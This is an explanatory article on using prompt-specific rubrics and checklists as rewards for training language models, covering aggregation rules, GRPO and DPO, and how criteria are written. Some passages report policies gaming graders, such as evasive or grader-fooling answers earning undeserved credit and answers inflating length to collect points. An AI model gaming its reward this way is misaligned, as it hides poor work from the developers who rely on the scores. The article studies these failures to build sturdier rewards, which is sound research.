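# Prompt-specific rubrics and checklists as reward signals for language models

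## What are prompt-specific rubrics, and what do they replace?

A prompt-specific rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt, the request a user gives to a language model. The idea comes from education, where teachers grade essays against such lists. Since 2025, AI developers have also used these rubrics to train models. The model being trained, called the policy, answers the prompt. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against the rubric, and a formula turns its verdicts into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to produce high-reward answers more often.

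*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. The checklist for this prompt has two questions: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation of the English sentence. Without the checklist, a judge gave each answer one overall score out of 100, and both a correct translation and a string of garbled fragments from several languages got 100. With the checklist, the same judge gave the translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0.

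An overall score can sometimes separate a good answer from a bad one. On a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, the judge without a checklist gave a sensible answer 100 and a garbled one 0. On the Spanish prompt, the checklist method's checking program, which is code that tests a criterion exactly, passed both answers. The method separated them by asking the judge narrower questions.

### The parts of a rubric

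A rubric usually gives each criterion a weight. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. Viswanathan and colleagues add that an answer should count as acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every item.

Many rubrics are longer and less strict than the Spanish one. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. One question describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Its rubric is paraphrased below.

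| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, which comes to 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
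| Notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Gives only the full calculated dose, with no word on overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

The second criterion contains a fact specific to this prompt, the figure of 150 mEq. The model that wrote the list (the rubric generator) took that figure from a reference answer, a trusted answer that Gunjal and colleagues gave it. The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault.

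A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight, and in generated rubrics it sometimes doesn't. In a chemistry rubric from the same project, one pitfall is worded as a requirement that the answer *not* make a certain mistake about solubility, again with a weight of −1. A judge who read that literally would take a point from an answer that avoided the mistake. For training, Gunjal and colleagues worded every pitfall positively, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and gave it a positive weight.

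The verdict on a criterion can be yes or no, or a graded score. Viswanathan and colleagues write yes/no questions but have the judge answer each with a number from 0 to 100. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), borrows three terms from educational assessment to describe how detailed a rubric is. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into minimal yes/no statements. The survey treats holistic rubrics as a forerunner because they have no separate criteria to inspect.

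### Other ways of rewarding a model

Before rubrics, the dominant method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, people prefer the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first score is one point higher. Developers train the reward model to give the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

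The recorded choices don't include reasons, so a reward model can learn the wrong ones. Gunjal and colleagues say such models tend to overfit to surface features, including answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. A developer could not have seen this from the resulting scores. The scores can also be erratic. Viswanathan and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for a sentence with the word "dense", a leading reward model gave 33.1 to one acceptable sentence and 8.0 to another.

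Instead of collecting human comparisons, developers can ask a capable language model to rate each answer, say from 1 to 10, and use the rating as the reward. The judge model then has to determine what matters in each case, and the rating alone does not show which criteria it used.

A more structured approach gives the judge the same few criteria for every prompt. To build *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of about 256,000 answers to 64,000 instructions, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written guidance on what each score means. Averaging the four ratings gives a reward. On one set of human comparisons, a reward model trained with the separate ratings picked the preferred answer 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for one trained with overall ratings. On three other sets, the two were within a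 percentage point of each other. The comparison is also confounded, because GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when it gave the separate ratings but only one at a time when it gave the overall ones.

In principle, "instruction-following" covers everything a request demands. But the judge has to identify those demands again for each answer, and no one can tell from a rating of 3 which of them the answer missed.

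Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces the short labels with written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of randomly drawn principles, then learns from the revisions. In the second, a model uses a principle to choose the better of two answers. Those choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues wanted training goals that people could read. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect, even when a developer publishes them.

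Mu and colleagues object that the principles are too general. An instruction to choose the less harmful response gives the model wide discretion over what counts as harm, while a company with a product needs detailed rules about which requests to refuse and in what style.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid judgment. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on this reward is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. Where these checks exist, they are usually preferable. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call them cheaper and less subjective than rubrics. They think the case for rubrics is strongest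 in tasks that call for partial credit or for qualities such as clear explanation and safety, which no outside check can settle. On the bicarbonate question, an exact check could confirm the figure of 150 mEq, but not whether the answer explained why the full 780 would be dangerous.

### GRPO and DPO

All these methods produce a score or a preference, which a training algorithm then uses to update the policy. Two algorithms recur in work on rubrics.

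Shao, Wang and colleagues developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 become roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. It then makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less probable. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The older algorithm PPO needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, and that network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO needs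 no critic because it uses the group's scores as the baseline. Because GRPO relies on comparison within the group, developers often sample far more answers per prompt than with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every answer in a GRPO group succeeds, or every answer fails, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt except through the penalty. With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens whenever a problem is much too easy or much too hard. A rubric with seven weighted criteria can still give different scores to answers that all fall short.

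Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of answers, one marked as better. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same aim as RLHF, which is high reward without much drift from a reference model. They derive an exact formula for the best policy under a given reward, then solve it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer equals β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the leftover term cancels. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. Updates are larger where the policy currently ranks a pair wrongly. In DPO, a rubric is used only to decide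 which answer in a pair is better, while GRPO also uses the size of the gap between their scores.

### From evaluation to training, 2024 to 2026

The Rule-Based Rewards of Mu and colleagues, from November 2024, already had most of the components of prompt-specific rubrics. They broke OpenAI's safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer judges the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, a linear formula with fitted weights combines the estimates, and the result is added to an ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. They split the policy up because models classified narrow propositions more accurately than they rated whole answers against a long document. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader, with the mean against the researchers' handmade labels ranging from 44% for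 the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. The criteria varied with the type of response that the policy called for (a flat refusal, a gentler refusal or compliance), so two requests that called for the same type were graded against the same list.

Also in 2024, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, in which a language model writes a yes/no checklist for each instruction. They used the checklists to evaluate answers and to help a model revise its own answers without training it. Chen and colleagues report that human graders agreed with one another substantially more often when they had the checklists.

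HealthBench, a test set for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, followed in May 2025. It covers 5,000 health conversations, with nearly ten criteria per conversation. It was made for evaluation, but it also gave later researchers a large set of criteria that no language model had written, and several of them trained models on part of it.

Two papers from July 2025 used per-prompt criteria as the training reward. Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics for some 40,000 questions in medicine and science and trained with GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and trained with DPO. They believed they were the first to use checklists in reinforcement learning. Given earlier work by Mu and colleagues, that claim holds best for checklists generated from each instruction.

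The method spread quickly. A mid-2026 survey by Chen and colleagues covers rubrics for legal and financial work, images and video, and agents that carry out multi-step research, as well as systems in which the model being trained writes its own criteria. In August 2026, Shan and Shao found rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for instance, describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. Shan and Shao caution that developers often document these practices only in part, so it is hard to tell how much a commercial model's training relies on them.

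### Constitutions and rubrics on one scale

Shan and Shao also propose relating per-prompt rubrics to the written principles of Constitutional AI using Bayesian notation. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what one expects before seeing the data, and a posterior describes what one expects afterwards. Here the data is the prompt, x. A constitution is then a prior over criteria, P(R), which developers fix before any prompt arrives, and a per-prompt rubric comes from the posterior, P(R | x). A list of criteria for a whole field, such as medicine, lies between the two.

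Shan and Shao acknowledge that current systems do less than the notation implies. Most rubric generators calculate no probabilities and return one list per prompt. The ordering is still useful because it replaces a choice between two kinds of method with a question of how much the criteria should depend on the prompt. The safety rules of Mu and colleagues fall somewhere in the middle of this scale. Viswanathan and colleagues combine the two ends by adding one fixed requirement, with the maximum weight of 100, to each generated checklist. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the request's context and tone.

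## How does a list of criteria become a reward?

A judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward. Developers can choose among several kinds of verdict and several rules, and these choices affect which answers the policy learns to write.

### The weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues used a weighted sum in one version of their Rubrics as Rewards pipeline. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer met each criterion. This formula then gave the answer's reward, r:

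r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. GRPO compared the 16 rewards and updated the policy, which then answered the next batch of prompts. Training ran for 300 steps.

An exact check, as used in mathematics and programming, is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, so the formula reduces to r = c₁.

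The bicarbonate rubric is an example of the sum with several criteria. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the rubric generator's numerical weights with one weight for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. Suppose a group contains only three answers instead of 16.

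| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Reward | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose: calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it at once | Formula, calculation | 1.7 | 0.32 | −0.98 |
| Safe dose: recommends 150 mEq and explains why, with no calculation | Dose, reason for partial correction, pitfall avoided | 2.6 | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Complete | All seven | 5.3 | 1.00 | +1.37 |

The full-dose answer uses the patient's weight but ignores the blood values, so it gets no credit for accurate patient data. The three rewards have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.29, which give the values in the last column. GRPO makes the safe-dose answer less probable, even though its advice is sound, because the group contains a better answer. If the group contained only the safe-dose and full-dose answers, the safe-dose answer's value would be +1.

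Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight so that rewards are comparable across prompts with different rubrics. The division doesn't change the values GRPO computes, because all answers to a prompt share the same divisor and GRPO rescales by the standard deviation. Without it, points of 1.7, 2.6 and 5.3 would lead to the same update.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give two arguments for splitting a reward up in this way in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. One is that it allows partial credit. Seven yes/no verdicts can combine in 128 ways. Some combinations add up to the same total, but the weights in the bicarbonate example still allow 34 different rewards, while an exact check allows only two.

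Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that adding up criteria reduces noise, because the judge's errors on different criteria partly cancel if they are independent. Compared with a single, equally noisy verdict, the variance falls by a factor of W² / Σw², where w is each criterion's weight and W is the total weight. For the bicarbonate rubric this factor is 6.4, close to the maximum of 7 that equal weights would give. They acknowledge that systematic errors do not cancel. For instance, a judge that favors confident wording could make the same mistake on all seven criteria.

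### Positive and negative wording

The 0.9 points for a Pitfall criterion should go to answers that avoid the mistake. But the published bicarbonate criterion describes an answer that makes the mistake, giving only the full calculated dose and not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. This wording follows from the rubric generator's instructions, under which pitfalls begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and have a weight of −1 or −2.

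Combining the published wording with the training weights reverses the criterion. A judge who read it literally would award its 0.9 points only to the full-dose answer. The rewards would then be 0.49 for the full dose, 0.32 for the safe dose and 0.83 for the complete answer, so the policy would learn to prefer giving 780 mEq at once to giving the safe 150 mEq.

Developers can avoid the problem by rewording the criterion or by keeping the fault and its negative weight together. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses negative weights to subtract points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights only, so a perfect answer gets exactly 1. With the original formula and the generator's own weights, a perfect answer to the bicarbonate question would get 22/21.

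*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a developer can always turn a negative criterion into a positive one, so a method that allows only positive weights loses nothing. Under GRPO, the two conventions give identical values, because an answer with the fault ends up the same number of points behind an answer without it. This equivalence fails when the formula raises negative totals to 0, as in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Two bad answers can then get the same reward even if one has many more faults.

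Pitfalls may matter less in practice than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from the rubrics in one experiment, the trained model's score on HealthBench prompts stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the generator's pitfalls were not specific enough to catch the model's real mistakes.

### More than yes or no

A yes/no verdict gives 0 both to an answer that omits a fact and to one that gets it wrong. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), Zhu, Xia and colleagues separate these cases by having the judge give negative credit for incorrect content. Their yes/no runs reached higher rewards in training (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75). With the same kind of rubric, though, yes/no scoring led to a lower average on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). They suggest that yes/no scoring favours long answers, which can touch on more criteria and lose nothing for any false content they add.

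A criterion's score can also reflect the judge's confidence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the score is the log-probability that the judge outputs "yes" minus the log-probability that it outputs "no". These scores separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on criteria that are easier to judge, so a criterion's weight alone doesn't determine its influence on the reward. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain, Δ, as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by Δ.

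Suppose a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. On the criterion for the recommended dose, answers that meet it average 0.95 and answers that don't average 0.05. On the criterion for accurate use of the patient's data, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each official weight by the gap between the two averages turns weights of 1.0 and 0.7 into effective weights of 0.90 and 0.14.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain can make the ranking of answers worse, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B as the judge, counting a group of answers as correctly ranked if answers that met more criteria always got higher rewards. On one dataset, rescaling reduced the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though it used the true labels. Yes/no verdicts did much worse,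 at 31.4%, because they produced many ties. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the graded scores but cap how far apart any one criterion can put two answers.

### One verdict per criterion or one score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the prompt, the answer and all the criteria with their labels. The judge is instructed to consider the criteria as a whole and return one rating from 1 to 10, which code then rescales to between 0 and 1.

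Explicit aggregation gives the developer more control. Someone who wants the dose to count twice as much can double its weight and calculate the effect in advance. The separate verdicts also show why an answer lost points. With implicit aggregation, the developer can change a label but cannot know how much this will affect the judge's rating, and a rating of 7 doesn't show which criteria the answer missed. Bhattarai and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which the judge sees the whole rubric in one call but returns a separate score for each criterion, and code adds up the scores.

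Implicit aggregation does not depend on hand-picked weights. A fixed weight of 0.7 for every Important criterion is a guess and cannot be right for all prompts. The judge's score can also reflect how criteria interact. For example, a correct formula is worth little if the final dose is dangerous. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They write that fixed weighted sums offer "more control" but may be brittle, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

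The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of brittleness. The developers trained a medical model for 200 steps with each method. The scores below come from two HealthBench test sets, with and without an adjustment for answer length.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
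| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Answers grew to about twice the length under explicit aggregation as under implicit aggregation. Heo and colleagues suggest that this happened because a sum rises with every further criterion an answer meets, while a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once additions no longer noticeably improve the answer. They chose implicit aggregation for their model. They trained most of their configurations only once, but the 28-point gap on the adjusted Hard score is hard to attribute to chance.

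Implicit aggregation also has a weakness, because the whole reward depends on one judgment. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) criticizes both this and fixed weights, and reports that rewards that account for a rubric's complexity outperform both methods. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the single score but uses two judges, which rate each answer from 1 to 5. Each judge's score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 thus contributes 4.4 instead of 4. The more confident judge's score gets more weight, and one variant leaves out answers on which the two judges differ too much.

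### Checklist scores and preference pairs

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), the pipeline Viswanathan and colleagues describe in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, does all its scoring before training starts. The policy writes two answers to each instruction, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. The larger model's instructions define 100 as an optimal answer to the question, 50 as an adequate one with notable flaws, and 0 as a failure or an answer with a critical error.

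A single score of this kind is noisy, so Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores per item and average them. When they trained models with as few as three samples per item, the results were comparable on two instruction-following benchmarks. On another, FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and the models got notably worse at following restrictions on content and situation.

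Language models are bad at exact tasks such as counting letters, so RLCF adds a checking program where it can. A model writes the program, but is instructed to do so only if code can settle the question perfectly. To discourage approximations, the instructions say that a reliable and cheap human expert will handle everything else, although the judge actually does this.

RLCF scores the program's result as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score. If an answer lacks the required word "dense" but the judge mistakenly gives it 80 for that item, the item's score is 40. A mistaken judge can therefore shift an item's score by up to 50 points even when the program is exactly right. But averaging also limits the error when a program is too lenient, like the one that passed the garbled Spanish translation.

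Each item also has an importance weight from 0 to 100. In the checklist for "make a sentence with 'dense'", using the required word has a weight of 100 and correct grammar has a weight of 75. An answer that scored 98 and 90 on these items would get a weighted average of (100 × 98 + 75 × 90) / 175, or 94.6, before counting the fixed requirement that RLCF adds to every checklist.

RLCF uses these scores to select pairs of answers for DPO. It keeps the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on any single item, because a gap in the overall score might only be the sum of tiny differences. The answer with the higher overall score becomes the preferred one, so a pair may be kept because of one item even when the preference depends on the others.

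Viswanathan and colleagues found only slight differences when they instead selected pairs by the gap in overall score. When they discarded 90% of the pairs, performance fell sharply under both rules. They conclude that the method works because of the checklist scores themselves.

### Sending criteria to programs

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei, uses programs to score the criteria they can check. The policy answers questions about images, and many of the questions require an exact result but also have looser requirements. The rubric generator marks each criterion as checkable or not. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image. For the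 remaining criteria, a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data used to train the grading model, programs checked 61% of the criteria.

Yu and colleagues withhold the correct value from the grading model while it extracts a value from the answer, since it might copy the correct one instead. They never give it the image, since it might solve the problem itself and credit the policy with the solution.

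They also forbid having the language model judge a criterion "true" or "false" and then having a program check that the answer is "true". If the criterion were that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle, the language model would already have decided whether it was met, so the program would add nothing.

One example asks which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. An evasive answer describes "the main heat exchange vessel of the system" at length and never uses the word "boiler". A judge gave it full credit because the description fits. The extractor found no name, so the program returned 0.

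Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers of four kinds and compared their method, which checks some criteria with programs, with one that leaves every criterion to the judge. On ordinary answers the two were about equally accurate, 95.0% with programs and 95.3% without. Programs reduced undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never reach a conclusion, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers designed to fool the grader. These modest reductions matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because training reinforces whatever earns credit.

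When a program grades answers on a scale, the scores can bunch together. For example, a transcription with one wrong character and another with ten may both score above 0.9. The method therefore stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers before adding them up. If the pass mark is below 0.90, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all the answers fall below the pass mark, their stretched scores stay between 0 and 0.5, so the best answer in a bad group does not get full credit.

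### When minor criteria make up for an essential one

A sum allows an answer to make up for a serious failure with smaller merits. Suppose a fourth answer to the bicarbonate question meets every criterion except the dose, and recommends 400 mEq. It earns 4.3 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.81, while the safe-dose answer gets 0.49. The instructions to the rubric generator define an Essential criterion as one whose omission makes the answer invalid, but missing one here lowers the reward by 19%. Similarly, in RLCF an answer is acceptable only if it passes every item, but the reward is an average.

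Yu and colleagues respond with hierarchical aggregation. They label each criterion as essential or additional and compute a weighted sum as usual, but set the reward to zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two or more of them. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only for answers that pass this check.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a less drastic rule. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, one for each phase of the task. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group, and the points from all groups are added together. In the bicarbonate example, one group could contain the dose, the reason for partial correction and the pitfall (2.6 points), and the other the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the note on severity (2.7 points).

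| Answer | Weighted sum | Zero if an essential criterion fails | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dose | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Wrong dose, otherwise complete | 0.81 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The strict rule gives no reward to the answer with the wrong dose, but it also gives none to the safe answer, which omits the formula that the rubric lists as essential too. If the group of sampled answers contained no complete answer, every reward would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal under GRPO. Grouping the criteria preserves more distinctions between answers, though here it still scores the answer with the wrong dose slightly higher than the safe one.

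Yu and colleagues compare their whole system with training on exact checks, so their results do not isolate the effect of the strict rule. Lv and colleagues tested a related rule, in which failing one criterion cancels the credit for others that depend on it. On a set of HealthBench prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.6 with this rule and 56.7 with a plain sum, while a Llama model scored 53.0 and 54.1. Lv and colleagues consider such rules brittle because a single mistake by the judge can cancel credit that the answer deserved.

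Their own method discounts dependent criteria instead of cancelling them. Before training, they map which criteria depend on which others. If a criterion depends on one other, its adjusted score is

q = p × (q′ + (1 − q′) × λ)

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q′ is the score of the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that survives if that other criterion fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak dependencies and 0.2 for strong ones. It is 0 where a criterion applies only if another holds, such as a penalty for leaving out a caveat that only medical advice requires. Suppose the explanation of partial correction depends strongly on the dose, and the judge gives 0.9 to the explanation and 0.5 to the dose. The explanation then counts for 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54. With λ at 1 throughout, the method becomes a plain sum. It scored 62.9 with the Qwen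 model and 62.5 with the Llama model, well above both alternatives.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares three aggregation rules while keeping the wording of the criteria the same. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained on medical prompts with each rule. A judge then scored its answers on physician-written HealthBench criteria that were not used in training and that concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. The model scored 26.0 after training with the weighted sum, 34.9 with all-or-nothing groups and 36.7 with implicit aggregation. Giving the criteria different weights in the sum led to a score of 25.3. The model had scored 54.1 before training, so all three rules lowered its score, though all-or-nothing groups and implicit aggregation lowered it less than the sum did.

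Strictness does not seem to explain the improvement. In a version that also rewrote each group of criteria as a single description, partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8). None of the better rules scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Merging the whole rubric into one all-or-nothing group gave a similar score, 36.9, but in about two thirds of the GRPO groups every response then received the same reward, which gave the policy no learning signal.

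The advantage was smaller in science, where a criterion may require a whole derivation. In that domain, the weighted sum lowered the model's score on the equivalent measure by 11.2 points. Implicit aggregation and grouping the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while rewriting each group as a single description recovered 7.5.

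## Who or what writes the criteria, and how?

If the criteria are wrong, no aggregation rule can fix the reward. Experts can write the criteria, or a language model can generate them. The automatic methods differ mainly in what they give the model besides the prompt, such as a reference answer, some flawed answers, or rubrics for similar prompts.

### Experts

To write a rubric, an expert reads the prompt, decides what a good answer should include and avoid, and gives each item a weight. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reprints a physician-written rubric from HealthBench for a prompt from a user in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit. An answer earns 10 points for explaining that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and loses 10 for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor could not perform on herself.

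Expert rubrics take a lot of time to write and vary in quality. The rubric for the rural health post gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) left out the chemistry tasks from one expert-written benchmark because some criteria were vague and others required inconsistent numerical precision. Experts may also ask for more than they would write themselves. Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench prompts against the physician-written criteria, and the answers earned 37% of the available points on average.

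### The prompt alone

The simplest automatic method is to give a model the prompt and ask for criteria. Dhole and Agichtein did this with the open model Qwen3-14B. For the user in labor, the model wrote ten criteria, including one that the answer should recommend immediate transfer if complications arise. The criteria were sensible but general, and none mentioned working with the health post's staff while waiting for transport.

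The model also mistakenly gave all five of its negative weights to good behavior, such as −5 for avoiding any suggestion of managing complications at home. The physicians' answers to the 300 prompts averaged slightly below zero under rubrics generated this way, and reversed signs may be part of the reason.

Criteria generated from the prompt alone can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen and colleagues at Meta tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges. It picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics generated from the prompt alone, and 66.8% when the generator had also seen sample answers. With Llama 3.1 405B as generator and judge, the figures were 57.4%, 41.5% and 56.0%, so sample answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it was still no higher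 than without a rubric.

### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a good rubric:

- It rests on expert knowledge.
- It covers several dimensions of quality, including common errors.
- It gives more weight to the criteria that matter more.
- A judge can check each item on its own, without outside information or specialist knowledge.

Rubrics as Rewards uses a reference answer in place of an expert. The rubric generator takes the question and the reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The medical rubrics average 7.5 items. The instructions describe the reference answer as ideal but not exhaustive, and tell the generator to use it only as guidance.

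Even so, generators tend to turn the details of one good answer into requirements for all answers. The reference answer to the bicarbonate question calls 150 mEq "a prudent approach" for the first four hours. The rubric makes that figure Essential, so a judge would probably fail an answer that recommended a different but equally cautious dose. Tkachenko and colleagues found the same problem when they had a model compare answers with an expert's and turn the flaws it found into criteria. The criteria required the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalizing valid alternatives.

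A short reference answer gives the generator little material for a rubric. The reference answer to one chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven items, most of which the generator took from the question or its own knowledge. One criterion, labeled Important, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", repeating what looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question.

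Despite these faults, reference answers help. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on generated rubrics and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 35.9% when the rubric generator had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. A policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Changing the generator mattered about as much. Without reference answers, policies trained on rubrics from six different models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%.

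### Flawed answers

Most prompts from ordinary users come without a reference answer, so RLCF, the pipeline in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, derives its checklists from answers of varying quality. Viswanathan and colleagues define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes an answer fail. In their candidate-based method, four small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail.

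The researchers compared these checklists with direct ones, which the same large model wrote from the instruction alone. They rated checklists for 50 instructions by hand and had GPT-4o rate 500. In the table, "natural" means the items follow from the instruction, and "atomic" means each item tests one thing.

| Rater and checklist | Natural | Objective | Comprehensive | Atomic | Preferred overall |
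|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: direct | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0% |
| By hand: candidate-based | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o: direct | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o: candidate-based | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2% |

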